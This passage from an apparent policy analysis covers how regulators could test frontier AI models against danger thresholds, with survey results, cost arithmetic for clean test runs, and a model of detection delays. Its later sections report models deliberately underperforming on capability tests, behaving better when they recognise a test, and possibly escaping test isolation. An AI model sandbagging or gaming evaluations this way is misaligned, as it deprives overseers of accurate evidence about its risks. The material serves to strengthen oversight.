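| Meta, cyber | Whether the model can cheaply or quickly find and exploit flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find |

Jackson and colleagues complain that many policies use words such as "meaningful" or "significant" without defining them. Most policies also compare a new model with existing AI models, so a series of small increases can each look acceptable while the total danger grows. OpenAI's biology threshold avoids this by using a fixed year as the baseline. OpenAI also proposed a numerical cyber threshold, a doubling of an operator's productivity on key tasks, but later dropped it. Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

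### What 166 experts wanted

In autumn 2024, researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI asked 166 experts how much they agreed with 98 statements about thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives average scores on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
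| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Accredited third parties should check whether models exceed thresholds | 1.28 |
| The limitations of existing tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.21 |
| Panels of companies, governments, academics and others should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
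| Studies of human uplift should inform capability thresholds | 0.61 |
| Some thresholds should use training computation | 0.28 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts strongly favoured thresholds that outsiders can verify, but almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical. These views are hard to combine because outsiders can check a numerical threshold, such as whether training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but can only argue about whether a model's help is "meaningful".

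Experts disagreed most about training computation. Those outside the private sector tended to agree that regulators should use it to pick out models for closer scrutiny (0.79), while those in it tended to disagree slightly (−0.17). The published averages could come from as few as 12 private-sector answers, so this difference deserves little weight. Only 116 people finished the survey, which had no direct question about whether thresholds are a good idea. The answers also predate the biology trial and the test incidents of 2026.

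### A proposal in three stages

The following proposed programme combines staged testing with an interim limit. Before each stage, the regulator would publish which results would lead to which decisions.

| | Screening | Realistic tasks | Large-scale tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Short tests of every leading model | 20 long runs on each of ten tasks, in proven isolation | About 3,000 runs, or a trial with several hundred people |
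| Question | Which models might be able to cause severe harm? | Can the model complete a dangerous task, and does it do anything unauthorised? | How often does this happen, or how much does the model help people? |
| Go on if | The model matches human experts or beats every model that later stages have cleared | It completes one task or takes one unauthorised action | This is the last stage |
| Stop if | It scores well below models that later stages have cleared | It does neither, on tasks that testers have shown to be solvable | Bad results settle the question early |
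| Limit meanwhile | The developer's current safeguards, and no downloadable copies | The same, plus stronger safeguards and access for vetted users only | The same as for realistic tasks, until the results are out |

Screening models is cheap. If each answer cost 10 cents, putting 500 questions to 30 models would cost $1,500. A high score would be enough to tighten the limit, but a low score would leave existing safeguards in place, because a modest test is not enough evidence to loosen a limit on a catastrophic hazard. At first, regulators would have no cleared models for comparison, so every leading model would have to go on to be tested on realistic tasks.

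At $300 a run, the 200 runs on realistic tasks would cost $60,000. One complete success is sufficient evidence that the model can do the task. A lack of successes is less informative, because a model that succeeds 14 per cent of the time on a task still has about a 5 per cent chance of failing all 20 runs. If a model escapes from the test system at any stage, all runs would stop until the testers had repaired the isolation and proved again that it works.

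The last stage needs a different test for each type of harm. Automated runs can measure how often a model does something unauthorised, but measuring uplift requires human participants. In the biology case, detecting an increase from 5 to 10 per cent would take about 860 participants and up to $11 million, so a regulator could not repeat the trial for every model. It could instead run one trial for each new generation of models, testing only the most worrying capability.

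For such a trial, the regulator might promise to loosen the safeguards if the results rule out a doubling, keep them permanently if the results show a clear increase, and otherwise extend the interim limit once while it collects more data.

The strict limit would remain until the results came out, so that a developer could not gain by delaying access to the model. But this could leave a harmless model under unnecessary restrictions for months. The interim safeguards should therefore block only a narrow range of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's classifiers are meant to do.

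### What 3,000 clean runs would show

The arithmetic for rare accidents applies here too: if *n* independent runs are clean, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour is about 3/*n*. Epoch AI, a research institute, allowed $300 per problem in a mathematics test in 2026. At that price, the cost rises as follows:

| Rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Cost at $300 a run |
|---|---|---|
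| Above 1 in 100 | 300 | $90,000 |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $900,000 |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $9 million |
| Above 1 in a million | 3 million | $900 million |

Each cost covers one model and one behaviour, although testers could look for several behaviours in the same runs. The price per run is realistic for long cyber tasks, since a median run on AISI's hardest network cost between $168 and $429.

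Whether 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how many people use the model. If users gave it a million similar tasks a day, that rate would mean 1,000 incidents a day. Testing for a rate of 1 in a million before release is hardly more practical than Weinberg's 8 billion mice, so the developer of a widely used model has to rely partly on monitoring after release to detect rare behaviour.

Requiring 3,000 clean runs would also reject many good models. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 26 per cent chance of at least one event in 3,000 runs. The regulator could instead require about 4,750 runs and allow one event. This would still rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 and would reduce the chance of wrongly rejecting that model to about 8 per cent, for an extra $525,000. The regulator has to choose the rule before the test, because adding runs only after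 a bad result would give a dangerous model a second chance to pass.

The calculation assumes independent runs, but runs on the same task tend to go the same way. A common correction for repeated measurements gives the effective number of runs as

*n*ₑ = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

where *m* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* measures how similar runs on the same task are. If they are no more alike than runs on different tasks, *ρ* is 0. If every run on a task has the same outcome, *ρ* is 1.

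Suppose testers run 100 tasks 30 times each, and *ρ* is 0.1. The 3,000 runs are then equivalent to only about 770 independent runs, which rule out a rate above roughly 1 in 250. Matching 3,000 independent runs would take 390 tasks with 30 runs each and cost $3.5 million. The testers could instead run 3,000 different tasks once each, which would cost the same to run as the original plan but much more to prepare.

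The correction is only approximate for rare events. Testers can't estimate *ρ* from clean runs, which all have the same outcome, so they would have to take its value from earlier tests in which something went wrong. They should also reset the system completely between runs, since one of AISI's agents left material online that later agents used.

### Noticing a crossing too late

Testers also have to decide how to divide their effort between tests for mild and severe dangers. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this choice. The model places all dangers on a single scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in the paper's examples. In the model, every AI system has a true level that rises over time, and testers use the highest level they detect as their estimate of it.

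At each level, the tests have a sensitivity *r*, the rate at which they detect that a system has reached that level. There are no false alarms, so a test for a level above the system's true level always comes back negative. The model also assumes that missing a danger at one level does not make a miss at another level more likely. If the sensitivity is the same at every level, the chance of failing to notice that a system at true level *y* has passed threshold *T* is

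e^(−*r*(*y* − *T*))

This has the same form as e^(−*pn*), the chance of *n* clean runs. The further a system goes beyond the threshold, the more tests can detect the crossing. If sensitivity varies, the exponent becomes the total sensitivity between *T* and *y*.

Bova and colleagues set the threshold at level 5 and compared two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. Their results correspond to sensitivities of 2 and 0.5.

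- With equal effort at every level, the more sensitive tests notice the crossing 0.5 levels late on average. The less sensitive ones notice it 1.5 levels late and have a chance of just under 10 per cent of missing it altogether.
- If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of missing the crossing rises to about 10 per cent for the better tests and 40 per cent for the weaker ones.
- If the threshold itself lies above the point where testing drops off, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80 per cent for both.

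The average delays include only the crossings that testers eventually notice. If one level corresponds to a doubling in the length of task a model can complete, and each doubling takes four months, then a delay of 1.5 levels lasts six months. The developer might release several models under the wrong limit in that time.

Testers who work only near the threshold cannot see systems approaching it, and a government may cut the budget after a run of negative results. If they instead test only slightly above the current estimate of capability, which is usually too low, their next tests will also aim too low and the errors will build up. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. In the proposed programme, screening would follow the general trend, and at least some of the ten realistic tasks should be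 well beyond what current models can do.

Bova and colleagues admit that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They looked at real tests by METR and by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, but could not work out how sensitive the tests were. The model is therefore more useful for comparing ways of spending a budget than for predicting a delay. Its weakest assumption is probably that misses at different levels are unrelated, because a system that deliberately underperforms could do so at every level.

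### Who would run the tests and pay for them

The European Commission has the legal powers for such a programme. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But its evaluation unit has only 36 staff, or about one per model if tens of models pass the computing threshold (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

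Developers have voluntarily offered some access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called for third-party evaluators and for an exemption from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, pointed out that much of this had become law in Europe in August 2025. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to embedding outside evaluators and that Sam Altman had pledged OpenAI would do the same.

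Embedded evaluators could see a model before its release and learn how the developer gets the best performance from it, and both would help with realistic tasks. But a company that can withdraw the invitation has some power over the evaluators, and only two companies made the pledge. California law adds a little pressure by requiring large developers to report how much outside evaluators were involved with each new frontier model, though it sets no minimum.

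It would make sense for embedded evaluators to do the screening and for a public body, such as AISI or an enlarged EU unit, to choose and run the later tests. A compulsory fee for each model above the computing threshold could fund the work. If 30 models a year paid $1 million each, the $30 million would cover 20 sets of 3,000 runs and one trial with 860 people. To keep developers from shaping the tests, the regulator should fix the design before it collects the fee, much as HSE chose the type of release before it sought partners for Thorney Island. It would also have to publish success rates and methods without giving attackers usable instructions.

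### Weak elicitation

A test can also miss a dangerous capability because the testers didn't draw out the model's full abilities, a step known as elicitation. METR found that seven of the twelve company policies addressed elicitation. Magic's and xAI's policies set capability thresholds but were not among the seven. Even specialists can lack the time to do it well. Bova and colleagues note that METR tested an early version of OpenAI's o1 model with far fewer resources than its own example protocol recommended, and expected the scores to be too low.

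Running more tests does not make up for testers having worse tools than an attacker would. Suppose a well-equipped attacker would succeed ten times as often as the testers. Then 3,000 runs without a success rule out a success rate above 1 in 1,000 for the testers, but only above 1 in 100 for the attacker.

To check whether tests draw out a model's full ability, a regulator could give the same model and tasks to several independent teams and pay a bonus to the team with the highest score. If the scores differ widely, at least one team has failed to draw out that ability. If the scores are similar, the teams may still have all missed the same method, so the regulator should add a safety margin. AISI, Irregular and OpenAI have all tested GPT-6 Astra, but mostly on different tasks, so their scores can't be compared in this way. Uplift trials would need a similar check on the people using the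 model, such as a group with much longer training in how to use it.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that detects it is being tested may hide an ability or behave better than it would elsewhere. According to Bova and colleagues, Apollo Research found that some leading models deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities. Repeating a test does not help much, because the model may detect it every time.

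If a model recognises the test in two-thirds of the runs and always behaves well when it does, only 1,000 of 3,000 clean runs are informative. They rule out a misbehaviour rate above 3 in 1,000 in situations that the model takes to be real. If it recognises the test in every run, no number of runs can measure that rate.

Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by copying tasks from ordinary use, including irrelevant files and interruptions. OpenAI and AISI have both tried to make their simulations realistic, but AISI did not think it had solved the problem. Testers can also tell the model in some runs that it is being tested and in others that it is not. A difference in behaviour would show that the model's belief about being tested matters, but the absence of one would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model may not believe either statement.

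Monitoring after release avoids much of this problem because the situations are real. The experts in the Oxford survey strongly supported repeating evaluations at regular intervals (1.41) and supported evaluation after release (1.04). Monitoring works best for models that run on the developer's own computers, which is another reason for the interim limit to forbid downloadable copies.

### Eight times further on

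Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. AISI estimated in May 2026 that this length was doubling roughly every four months. If that continues, new models at the end of a one-year testing programme will be able to complete tasks about eight times as long as new models could at the start. The increase would be about 2.8 times over a six-month programme and 1.4 times over a two-month programme.

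The runs don't have to take long. If each takes 15 hours and the testers can do 100 at once, 3,000 runs take about 19 days. Preparation is slower; AISI spent five months working on its hardest network.

Standing test facilities would do much of this work in advance. They would keep secure computers, trained staff and a stock of unused tasks ready for the next model. Uplift trials would also require laboratories and a pool of volunteers. AISI already does something like this for cyber tests, reusing its simulated networks for successive models. But such networks soon become too easy, so a standing facility must constantly build new tasks. METR has proposed running uplift trials on a regular schedule, but nobody appears to do so. The planned British laboratory for AI and biosecurity could perhaps host them.

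A regulator could also set the threshold low enough to allow for progress during the test. Suppose the danger begins when models can complete tasks that take a person 40 hours. With a one-year programme, the stronger safeguards would have to start at 5 hours to cover models that appear before the result. With a two-month programme, they could start at 28 hours. If testing is slow, the safeguards therefore restrict many models that are still harmless. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, as quoted by METR, takes a small step in this direction by requiring developers to define at least one risk tier that their model has not yet reached. The requirement gives some warning but doesn't specify how far away that tier should be.

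Regulators could also tie safeguard deadlines to the measured trend in the length of tasks that models can complete. If current models can complete 10-hour tasks, the danger begins at 40 hours, and task length doubles every four months, the danger is eight months away. A developer that needs six months to build safeguards should start within two months. If the doubling time turns out to be three months, the developer should start immediately. The deadline would move whenever new measurements changed the trend, without anyone rewriting the rule.

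Neither the EU nor California does this, though both provide for reviews of their computing thresholds. METR tracks the trend in task length but considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it could not reliably measure the 40-hour threshold in this example. Bova and colleagues add that testers who rely too heavily on past trends may be late to notice when progress speeds up. A regulator could still use the trend to decide when developers must start building safeguards, since starting too early wastes only money and effort. But it should not lift safeguards based on a forecast without testing the model itself.
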